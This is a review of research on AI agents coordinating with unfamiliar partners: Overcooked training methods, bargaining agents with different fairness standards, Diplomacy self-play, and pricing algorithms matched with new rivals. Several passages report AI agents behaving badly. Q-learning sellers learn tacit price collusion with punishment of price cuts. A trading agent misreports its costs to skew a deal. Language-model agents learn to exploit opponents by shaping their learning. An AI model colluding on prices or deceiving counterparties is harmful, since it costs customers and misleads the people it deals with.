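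Jha and colleagues started with a small grid game. Two agents begin on opposite sides, lose 1 point every step, and earn 3 points for each step they spend on different green squares. If the squares stay in fixed places, one pair trained by self-play might learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while another pair learns the opposite. Fictitious co-play can teach an agent to go wherever its partner does not, but in this experiment the agents trained that way failed once the squares moved.

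In cross-environment training, the squares and starting positions changed every episode. The researchers then tested the agents on the standard arrangement, which they had kept out of training. An ideal agent would spend three steps walking and then gain 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for 191 of a possible 200, or 0.955. The cross-environment agents scored 0.931 on this test with partners from other runs.

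Practice in new places helps agents work with new partners. When the squares never move, an agent can rely on a rule such as "I always go up." Once they move, it has to pay attention to the squares and to its partner, and both habits are useful with a stranger. Agents without memory could not learn the game at all.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and scatters the onions, plates, pots and delivery points around them. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, all usable by two cooks. The researchers compared cross-environment training with ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, which makes the training partner partly random and has the agent predict the partner's moves. They trained each method for 3 billion steps.

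On the five standard kitchens, the cross-environment agents had the best average cross-play score, though they had never seen these kitchens and the other agents had trained in them. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained by fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero every time. Jha and colleagues explain that these agents learn sequences tied to one floor plan, such as going to the third cell from the left, rather than the general task of cooking and delivering soup.

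When the researchers trained cross-environment agents for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen, cross-play improved in that kitchen but got worse in new ones. The new kitchens reused the walls of the standard five, so the test covers rearranged kitchens better than unfamiliar floor plans.

The researchers then recruited 80 people to play in the two hardest standard kitchens. Cross-environment agents scored higher with people than agents trained by fictitious co-play, but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated the cross-environment agents as better partners. These agents collided with people least often and tended to get out of the way. Jha and colleagues note that getting out of the way can lower the score when the person is playing badly.

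### Unvisited situations and the redesign of Overcooked

These results fit the view of Gessler and colleagues that agents struggle with new partners in the original Overcooked layouts mostly because they saw too few situations in training. Cross-environment training shows agents more situations, so if this view is right, it could raise cross-play scores in Overcooked for that reason alone.

Gessler and colleagues therefore created OvercookedV2, a version of the game in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen and some information reaches only one of them. In one kitchen, only one cook sees the recipe, and the other has to work it out from the ingredients their partner carries. Agents in this kitchen must communicate through their actions, so a pair can develop a private code. Visiting more situations would not tell an agent which code a new partner uses.

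Benintendi and colleagues used this kitchen in October 2026 to test joint attention, the method that had let separately trained agents pick the same card. The method trains each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. Only useful objects such as pots and ingredients count, so a pair cannot meet this goal by attending to the same arbitrary patch of wall.

Joint attention scored 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 104.2 for ordinary self-play, 116.8 for other-play and 125.3 for training with a large entropy bonus. With 12 training runs per method, its lead over the entropy bonus is well within the margin of error. The cooks' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how much the method could help. Joint attention had a clearer advantage over self-play in a foraging game where two agents must choose the same apple out of eight and pick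 it up together, scoring 0.446 in cross-play compared with 0.229 for self-play.

Changing how the agents saw the kitchen mattered more than joint attention. Gessler and colleagues reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play in the same kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues got 116.8 and attribute the gain to centring each cook's view on the cook. In the original format, the view was fixed to the kitchen's coordinates, and agents formed conventions about particular positions that shuffling the ingredients did not remove. The format of an agent's data can therefore lead to conventions that its designers never considered.

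Joint attention also requires both agents to reveal what they are attending to in a form the other can use. Competing firms would have little reason to reveal so much about how their agents make decisions.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

An agent in a new market usually meets new partners and new surroundings at once. Jha and colleagues tried varying both by adding E3T's partly random partner to cross-environment training, and the cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspected that so much variation would need larger networks and longer training.

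Zhang, Liang and colleagues succeeded with a two-stage method in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). They first trained six partners separately in self-play across many generated kitchens, and kept copies from the early, middle and late stages of training. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with them, again across many kitchens. At each step the agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like next, which it could do well only by anticipating both its partner's move and the effect of its own.

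The researchers used a foraging game to separate the effects of new partners from those of new goal positions. Two agents had to reach the same one of two goals and stay there. All the training methods worked when both the partners and the goal positions were familiar. Ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals were in new positions. Cross-environment agents handled new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and varied goal positions.

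Training with varied partners in one layout therefore does not prepare an agent for other layouts, while training in varied layouts does, and sometimes prepares it for new partners too. The benefit with new partners was large in Overcooked, perhaps because they mostly caused trouble by leading the agent into situations it had not seen. In the foraging game, where the two agents had to choose the same goal, separately trained cross-environment agents still formed conventions that did not match.

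In Overcooked, the combined method beat cross-environment training in the five standard kitchens and 100 new ones. It also scored best with 73 human partners, who rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents. The test with human partners did not include E3T, which had beaten cross-environment training in the earlier human study.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs that the agent adjusts to its partner's ability. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent held an onion and could choose between two pots. With a well-trained partner, it used the nearer pot, where the partner was likely to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often chose the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup was made.

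The pool of partners was about as varied as a fictitious co-play pool. It scored 0.30 on a standard measure of how differently partners act in the same situations, well below the 0.43 of the most varied pool in the comparison. The advantage probably came from training across kitchens and from the prediction task, since performance dropped when the researchers removed that task.

### State blocking

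Firms cannot always generate thousands of realistic markets to train agents in. In a May 2026 paper, Kang and colleagues kept the kitchen the same and varied the partners. They trained partners to avoid particular situations, such as standing in a certain spot, and then trained the main agent to work with these partners.

With one blocked situation, the partner's reward at each step is:

penalised reward = ordinary reward − α / (distance from the blocked situation + ε)

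α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A cook that normally circulates clockwise may have to go the other way to avoid the blocked spot, but it still tries to deliver soup. The main agent spends half its training with such partners and half with copies of itself. It earns the ordinary reward and is not told which situation its partner is avoiding.

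Blocking some situations would make a partner useless. The main agent would learn little, for example, from a partner that cannot go near the onions. The researchers therefore estimate how much blocking each situation lowers the expected score, and call this loss ΔV. They choose situations to block with probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV), raising β from 0 to 1 during training. Every situation is equally likely to be chosen at first, but by the end a situation with a loss of 3 is chosen about 5% as often as one with no loss.

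State blocking did especially well in a game where four agents start in the centre of a grid and must each reach a different one of four targets. There are 24 ways to assign agents to targets. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with the partners they trained with and 77 with new partners. Fictitious co-play raised the score with new partners to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

The Overcooked results were less one-sided. The table gives average points with strangers, except in the second column.

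| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

State blocking had the best cross-play score in every kitchen. In Counter Circuit, its score fell from 168 to 38 when the researchers left out the blocked partners, and to 69 when they used only blocked partners. In a study with 40 people, the state-blocking agents scored highest in all five standard kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

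Cross-environment training did worse than fictitious co-play in three of these four kitchens, although Jha and colleagues had found it better on average across the five standard ones. One group trained fictitious co-play for 30 million steps and the other for 3 billion, and there may have been other differences. A small advantage of one method over another therefore deserves little weight unless another laboratory has reproduced it. There is much stronger evidence that the performance of agents trained by ordinary self-play collapses with unfamiliar partners, since nearly every study finds this.

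Kang and colleagues also paired agents from different training methods. State blocking had the highest average in these pairings too, and its agents often did better with another method's agents than those agents did with each other. The researchers had to leave out the cross-environment agents, whose input format was incompatible with the rest. Firms that connect separately built agents could run into the same incompatibility before strategy becomes an issue.

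### Inferring the partner's type

Training one agent with many partners can produce a compromise that works moderately well with all of them. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (February 2026), Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues instead trained several specialists and had the agent choose between them during play.

They begin with a pool of ten trained pairs and measure how similar any two pairs are:

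similarity of A and B = (score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of A₁ with A₂ + score of B₁ with B₂)

If two pairs score 200 and 160 in self-play, and the two mixed pairs score 100 and 80, the similarity is 180/360, or 0.5. An algorithm uses these figures to sort the pool into groups, and the researchers train one specialist for each group. In one kitchen, the algorithm found three groups.

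The agent also needs to recognise which group a stranger belongs to. The researchers train one network per group to predict what a partner from that group intends to do next, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. They also train a general network to predict this for partners of every kind. During play, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's, and uses that group's specialist. It starts with a random specialist because it has not yet seen its partner act.

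This method matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole pool in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. When the researchers enlarged the pool from 5 partners to 75 in Counter Circuit, both methods improved, but the specialists improved more. But the test partners were trained the same way as those in the pool, so a partner unlike any of the groups might be harder to work with.

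Identifying a partner's type also takes time. In the milk example, talks ended after one quote and one reply, so a purchasing agent that needed several messages to do so would have lost the deal before it could adapt.

An agent often cannot see everything its partner does. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied cooks who move in and out of each other's sight. Their agent continually estimates where its partner is and what the partner will probably do next. It also trains with artificial partners from a model that learned from both cooks' combined views. With 12 unfamiliar partners, it scored 249 in an open layout and 126 in a ring-shaped one, while the best competing methods scored 166 and 77. In the layout with the lowest scores, its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was too small to be meaningful.

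### What the games leave out

Neither game has prices. Every soup earns both cooks the same 20 points, so a cook who always gives way loses nothing if the team delivers more soup. A purchasing agent that always gave way would close many deals at whatever price the seller asked. Giving way made cross-environment agents pleasant to work with, but it could be expensive in a market. The games cannot be used to test this because the players never have to divide anything between them.

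The players' interests never conflict in these experiments, so unusual behaviour can only mean that a partner lacks skill or follows a different convention. In a negotiation, a very low offer might also be a tactic. If an agent adapts to the type of partner it thinks it has, a counterparty has a reason to imitate a tougher type. No partner in these experiments could gain by pretending in this way, so training with them gives an agent no practice in detecting it.

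Players also have no reason to cheat in these games, because a cook who promised onions and then kept them would lower their own score. Agents can therefore learn conventions in these games, but not norms such as refusing to deal with a firm that has broken an agreement.

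## Bargaining experiments: agents with different standards of a fair deal

A buyer and a seller can often choose among several deals that would leave both better off. Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, they rank these deals differently. A trading agent that practices with one partner may learn to accept only one of those deals.

### A game with two reasonable deals

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in a small game where two agents each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, but the first agent prefers B and the second prefers S.

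Even if the agents' owners want a fair outcome and not just the best one for themselves, they still need a welfare function to define "fair", and three common ones give different answers. Both agents can see the coin in the last row, so their choices always match.

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Sum | Worst-off agent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
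| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The sum favours B, the payoff of the worst-off agent favours S, and the product favours the coin.

Welfare functions rule out some deals. Suppose two agents must choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second agent would get one more point from (1, 11), but under an impartial standard it doesn't matter which agent gets which payoff. That makes (1, 11) equivalent to (11, 1), which is worse for both agents than (15, 10). Impartial standards also agree when the payoffs are mirror images, as in the dinner game where each diner has a favourite restaurant. There, a coin toss that both diners can see satisfies every impartial standard.

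In the B-and-S game, an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs and an agent that protects the worst-off both get nothing when they play each other. The agent that maximises the sum chooses B and the one that protects the worst-off chooses S, so they fail to match even though each gives up the outcome it would prefer for itself.

Real traders could get round this with a payment. Both could choose B, and the first could pay the second 1.5, leaving each with 2.5. But they would still have to agree on the size of the payment.

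### Pairing agents with the same and different standards

Stastny and colleagues compared two bargaining games with two games that have one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more in any round by cheating, but both earn less if both cheat than if both cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The agents cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

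The bargaining games were a repeated version of the B-and-S game and a modified Coin Game. In the Coin Game, the agents can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it than the other. One agent can also collect a "disagreement coin" alone if it has the right colour. Always collecting the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff. Under a standard that also values equality, the less favoured agent can sometimes take the disagreement coin.

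The researchers trained agents with two methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent considers how a change in its own policy will affect what its partner learns next, and the designer does not specify a welfare function. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the designer chooses a welfare function, and the agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises it and a punishment policy that it switches to when its partner seems to cheat. One group of the tit-for-tat agents maximised the sum of payoffs, and another maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

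An outcome scored 1 if it was the best possible under either standard, and 0 if cooperation failed completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated about as well as agents that had trained together. In the bargaining games, agents from separate runs scored slightly lower than agents that had trained together when both had the same standard, and much lower when their standards differed.

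In the modified Coin Game, one pairing of tit-for-tat agents with different standards scored only 0.12, while the same two standards scored 0.92 with the roles reversed. Stastny and colleagues observed that agents in this game sometimes punished a partner for trying to follow a different impartial standard, treating this as cheating, which may explain the difference. If the less favoured agent values equality and occasionally takes a disagreement coin to achieve it, a partner that maximises the sum of payoffs treats this as cheating. When the favoured agent is the one that values equality, it is willing to give more than its partner's standard requires, so neither agent has a reason to punish the other.

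The evidence from LOLA is more mixed. In the repeated B-and-S game, agents trained in separate runs learned different deals and then failed when paired, although nobody had given them a standard. In the modified Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs ended with fairly equal payoffs. The researchers labelled the less equal runs "utilitarian" for the comparison, and pairing agents from these runs with the others caused little extra failure. They also discarded some runs, including those in the B-and-S game where tit-for-tat agents meant to maximise the sum of payoffs had learned the equal outcome. The experiments therefore show what happens when standards clash, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a market.

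### Checking for another standard before punishing

Stastny and colleagues proposed agents that can follow more than one norm, which they call norm-adaptive. Their version of tit-for-tat works as follows:

1. The owner lists the welfare functions it would accept, and the agent has a cooperative policy for each.
2. The agent begins with one of them, which it picks at random or by preference.
3. If the partner's behaviour fits a different standard on the list, the agent draws again from the list and does not punish.
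4. If the partner's behaviour fits none of the standards, the agent treats it as cheating and punishes.

Suppose one agent in the B-and-S game always chooses S, and the other accepts either standard. Each time the flexible agent draws from its list of two, it has an even chance of picking S, so the agents tend to match after a few rounds.

The table gives cross-play scores in the modified Coin Game. Rows show the standards of the agent in one role, and columns show the standards of the agent in the other role.

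| | Sum only | Equality-minded only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality-minded only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. In the B-and-S game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common. Ensuring that the lists overlap could be hard in practice, because a firm might judge a price by last year's contract or by what its rivals pay, and its counterparty's owner may not have thought to list either.

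Agents might instead discuss which principle to use, as Stastny and colleagues suggested. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes an experiment close to this. Two language-model agents spent three rounds debating how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent had documents setting out an ethical framework, such as maximising total benefit or helping the worst-off. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The final allocation sometimes met fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. But the agents were dividing resources among other people and lost nothing by conceding, so the debate was easier than a negotiation between two firms. The agents with a framework also followed it inconsistently.

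### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts either standard will end up following the one its partner insists on. In the B-and-S game, an owner therefore has to choose between deploying a flexible agent and a stubborn one. The table gives the payoffs per round once play has settled, with the first agent's payoff first. Two flexible agents are equally likely to end up at B or S.

| | Second agent flexible | Second agent insists on S |
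|---|---|---|
| **First agent flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each owner does better with a stubborn agent if the other agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other is stubborn. The owners therefore face much the same problem as their agents did. If each expects the other to choose a flexible agent, both will choose stubborn ones, and the agents will earn nothing.

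A better algorithm cannot remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose the first agent, trained to choose B, could earn more than 2 a round against a partner trained to choose S. The first agent in the pair trained on S earns only 2, so it would gain by switching to the B-trained policy, and that pair would not have been in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second agent cannot earn more than 1 against a partner trained on B. Two agents that are each in equilibrium with their own training partners can therefore earn at most 2 and 1 when they insist on different deals, which is less in total than either deal would give them. According to Stastny and colleagues, an agent that exceeds this limit with strangers is no longer in equilibrium, and a counterparty can exploit it.

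*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar game in which one type of agent got its preferred outcome against every learning agent, while some other agents settled for the less favourable one. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that learned to exploit opponents by steering their learning, even when those opponents started with different habits. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor to LOLA and reports better cooperation and more resistance to exploitation. However, these results come from social dilemmas, and LOLA agents already cooperated with strangers in one such game, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

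Partners who meet repeatedly can also take turns. Alternating between B and S gives the two agents averages of 3 and 1.5, the same as the fair coin. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes a related game in which human players competed for unequal rewards, and some pairs came close to perfect alternation. Turn-taking was much more common when players could watch each other move before committing. But turn-taking is also a convention that a partner has to recognise. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 did poorly with a partner that alternated.

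### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a much larger game that mixes conflict with cooperation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, and everyone submits orders at the same time. A unit can support an ally's attack only if the two orders match exactly, so two players who both want to attack a third may fail because they made different assumptions about who would lead.

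In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play, with no records of human games. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. Self-play suits that version because the players' interests are completely opposed, and in such games an equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent.

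The seven-player results were very different. The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another and recorded the lone agent's share of the final score, where an equal share would be 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The "human-started" agent learned by a method similar to DORA's but began with networks trained on human games.

| Lone agent | Six other players | Lone agent's share |
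|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on the run |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

DORA did badly even among agents that differed from it only in random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that separate runs may converge to different equilibria, and that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the full game.

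The shares always add up to 100%, so when a lone agent did badly, the other six players gained, whereas in a failed deal both sides lose. A firm that enters a market with unfamiliar habits could be in the same position as the lone agent, and the firms already there would have little reason to help it adapt.

A later paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), describes agents that search for good moves but are penalized for departing from a model of human play. They were much stronger than agents that only imitated people, and predicted human moves at least as well. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues tested ordinary language models on the full game, including its negotiations, without training them for it.

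### Learning a group's existing conventions

An agent may not need many records of human behaviour to fit in. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined self-play with a few observations of the group that the agent would later join. The training objective for each agent is, in effect:

maximise average reward + λ × log-probability of the observed actions

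The second term is larger when the policy makes the group's observed actions more likely, and λ sets how much this counts.

In one experiment, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for each collision. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent from a left-hand group did badly in a right-hand one. Just 20 observed actions, two from each driver, were enough to guide training towards the group's convention. That is far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone, but the agent learned to drive through self-play and needed the observations only to identify which of the two conventions the group used.

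The method also helped in a hunting game in which two agents could each collect plants worth 1, or catch a stag together and earn 5 each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned the convention of hunting together, because hunting yields no reward while the partner is still unreliable. Agents given a moderate number of observations from a pair of hunters often learned to hunt, and they earned more than pairs trained together without the observations.

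This approach assumes the group has already settled on an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich also studied only cases in which agents gain nothing by departing from the convention, and left cases with partly conflicting interests to future work. In the B-and-S game, a newcomer would learn from a few observed rounds whether the group plays B or S, but not how the group treats an agent that holds out for the other deal.

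*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can learn rules together with the response to breaking them. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated place, such as a café or a clothes shop, where the other agents follow an arbitrary hidden norm, such as avoiding a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. An agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks without any violations. The best model managed this in 55.3% of cases. Models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations but learned little from watching others. A trading agent with the same weakness would have to break a market's rules, and be punished for it, to learn them.

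### Human standards of fairness

People also bring different standards to the same bargain. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports on ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to divide a sum worth a day or two's wages, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

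Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial societies. Responses varied just as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted every offer, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as often as low ones. The researchers link this to local gift-giving customs, under which someone who accepts a large gift must repay it whenever the giver chooses.

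Average offers were higher in societies where people gained more from working together or relied more on markets. These two factors accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers between societies. Individual traits such as age, sex and relative wealth made no significant difference. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players treated the unfamiliar game like the closest situation in their daily lives. A trading agent may likewise carry over habits from the market it was trained in.

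The experiment shows that people in one place can often reject an offer that most people in another place accept. It did not pair people from different societies, so it cannot show how often bargains between them would fail, or whether people would adapt after a few rejections.

### When the other side's payoffs are private

The agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments knew each other's payoffs. The tit-for-tat agents needed this knowledge even after training, because an agent that does not know its partner's payoffs cannot work out which deal has the largest combined payoff, or whether its partner is following a different standard of fairness.

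Firms rarely have this information and may have reason to mislead each other about it. In the milk example, a litre costs the wholesaler 70 cents and is worth 90 to the chain, so a price of 80 splits the gain equally. If the wholesaler's agent reports a cost of 78 and the chain's agent believes it, the price that appears to split the gain equally rises to 84, and the wholesaler gains 14 cents a litre instead of 10. An agent that can recognise several fair standards is still vulnerable to this, because the false report makes an unequal deal look equal.

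Experiments with people suggest that private payoffs can also change which standard bargainers use. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews experiments in which two players divided lottery tickets. Each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own cash prize, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Players who knew only their own prizes usually split the tickets almost equally, but when they knew both prizes, agreements shifted towards equal expected winnings. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, a 20–80 split of the tickets gives each player an expected $4.

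Hiding the prizes left the players with one obvious standard, so having less information does not always make agreement harder. Uncertainty about what the other side knows may be a bigger obstacle to agreement. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied which players knew both prizes and whether it was common knowledge who knew them. Disagreements were more frequent when it was not.

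Roth and Schoumaker also describe a thought experiment that closely resembles overfitting to a partner. A man bargains many times against opponents who, without his knowledge, have instructions to let him take 80% of the money. When he then meets someone with no such instructions, he has good reason to expect 80% again, and an opponent who knows his record takes a risk by asking for more than 20%. In their actual experiment, bargainers with different expectations did get different payoffs, and more than one set of expectations could sustain itself. An agent trained with a generous simulated seller may be as hard to bargain with as this man.

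Some newer agents cope well with unfamiliar bargaining problems or unfamiliar counterparties. The agents in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did well on negotiation problems they had never seen, but faced the same set of opponents as in training. A language-model buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) closed 75% of its deals with a seller it had not met in training. However, its training rewarded getting a good price rather than finding a division that both sides considered fair.

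Enoch Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied repeated games theoretically without assuming that agents know the payoffs. Each agent sees everyone's actions but only its own noisy payoffs. Kang proved that agents which keep updating their beliefs about the others, and eventually respond well to those beliefs, will come close to a Nash equilibrium. The result does not determine which equilibrium they reach or how much they lose on the way, and the experiments paired a single language model with itself. The proof also requires each agent to start by assigning some probability to the strategy its partner actually uses. An agent that has practised only with partners who choose B may assign none to a partner insisting on S.

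## Pricing algorithms matched with rivals they did not train with

Bargaining agents that fail to coordinate both lose a deal, but when two competing sellers fail to coordinate, their customers gain because the sellers can no longer keep prices high together. Researchers have measured this by matching trained sellers with new rivals in simulated markets.

### The two-firm pricing game

Most of these studies use a simulated market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made the standard test case. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. In every round, both firms set a price at the same time. The share of customers who buy from the first firm is:

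share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 represents the quality of the products, and 0.25 represents how different the products are. With a smaller number, customers would switch more readily to the cheaper one. The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. A firm's profit is its price minus 1, multiplied by its share.

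In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge 1.473, the competitive price. Each exponential term is then about 8.2, so each firm sells to 8.2/17.4, or 47%, of customers and earns about 0.223. The competitive price is above cost because a firm that charges slightly more than its rival still keeps some of its customers. If both firms charge 1.925, the price a monopolist that owned both would choose, each sells to only 36% of customers but earns 0.3375, or 51% more.

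Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) reduced the market to these two prices in *Artificial Collusion*. The table shows what a firm earns in one round.

| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.473** | 0.2229 | 0.3679 |
| **Firm charges 1.925** | 0.1180 | 0.3375 |

The low price earns more in that round whatever the rival does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A firm has a reason to keep its price high only if undercutting would reduce its later profits.

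Suppose both firms follow win-stay, lose-shift, charging the high price if their last prices were equal and the low price if they differed. If one firm undercuts, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price. If a firm values profit in the next round at 0.95 times the same profit now, charging the high price forever is worth 0.3375/0.05, or 6.75. Undercutting once is worth 0.3679 + 0.95 × 0.2229 + 0.95² × 6.75, or 6.67, so it is less profitable. If the rival always charged the high price, undercutting in every round would be worth 0.3679/0.05, or 7.36.

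The two versions of the collusion index are:

profit index = (average profit − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229)

price index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

For example, a price of 1.70 gives a price index of about 0.5 but a profit index of 0.71, because most of the gain in profit comes from the first part of the price rise.

### Sellers that learn together

The sellers that Calvano and colleagues trained used Q-learning. Each seller could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembered both prices from the previous round. Its table therefore held 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The sellers explored less over time. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price was 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. Training stopped once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

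Across 1,000 training runs, the profit index averaged 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the researchers varied the speed of learning and the amount of exploration. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues use a definition from economics under which collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives sellers a reason to keep prices high. High prices alone were therefore not enough to show collusion, because sellers might also charge them after failing to notice a better option.

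To test whether sellers punished price cuts, the researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round and then let both sellers follow their learned policies. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however large the forced cut was. The cut left the first seller worse off in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4% of its discounted profit.

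Two control experiments fit this explanation. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish anyone, learned nearly competitive prices. The profit index also fell to 0.16 when sellers gave future profits much less weight, with a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95. Rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would by itself account for about 0.12 of that.

Calvano and colleagues also expected trouble with new rivals, because firms would presumably train their software offline and different pairs of sellers may learn to coordinate in different ways. When they re-matched trained sellers from different runs, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, before further learning restored part of it. They concluded that the coordination was almost entirely specific to the pair. But the sellers were still learning after the re-match, so the experiment did not fully separate what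 they had learned before it from what they learned afterwards.

### Frozen policies and new rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues separated the two by freezing the policies. They used the same kind of market, with 20 prices and eight production costs from 1.0 to 1.7, and trained 250 pairs of sellers at each cost. With their training partners, the sellers had an average profit index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost.

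The researchers then paired sellers from runs that had the same costs and differed only in their random seed. Profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there as the pairs kept playing, so the drop was not just a temporary effect of the new pairing.

In a second test, the new rival also had a different production cost. A seller trained in a market where both firms had a cost of 1.2 might meet one from a market where both had a cost of 1.4. To make this change as mild as possible, the researchers raised product quality in step with cost, so the profits available from competition and from collusion stayed the same, and a seller's own competitive price did not change. The index still fell by 72% on average, from about 0.80 to about 0.22.

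Collusion fell by less when both the rival and its cost had changed than when only the rival had. The higher figures came mostly from pairings in which the lower-cost seller made large gains while its rival did not, so they do not mean that a different cost makes coordination easier. An average across both firms can look mildly collusive even if only one of them benefits.

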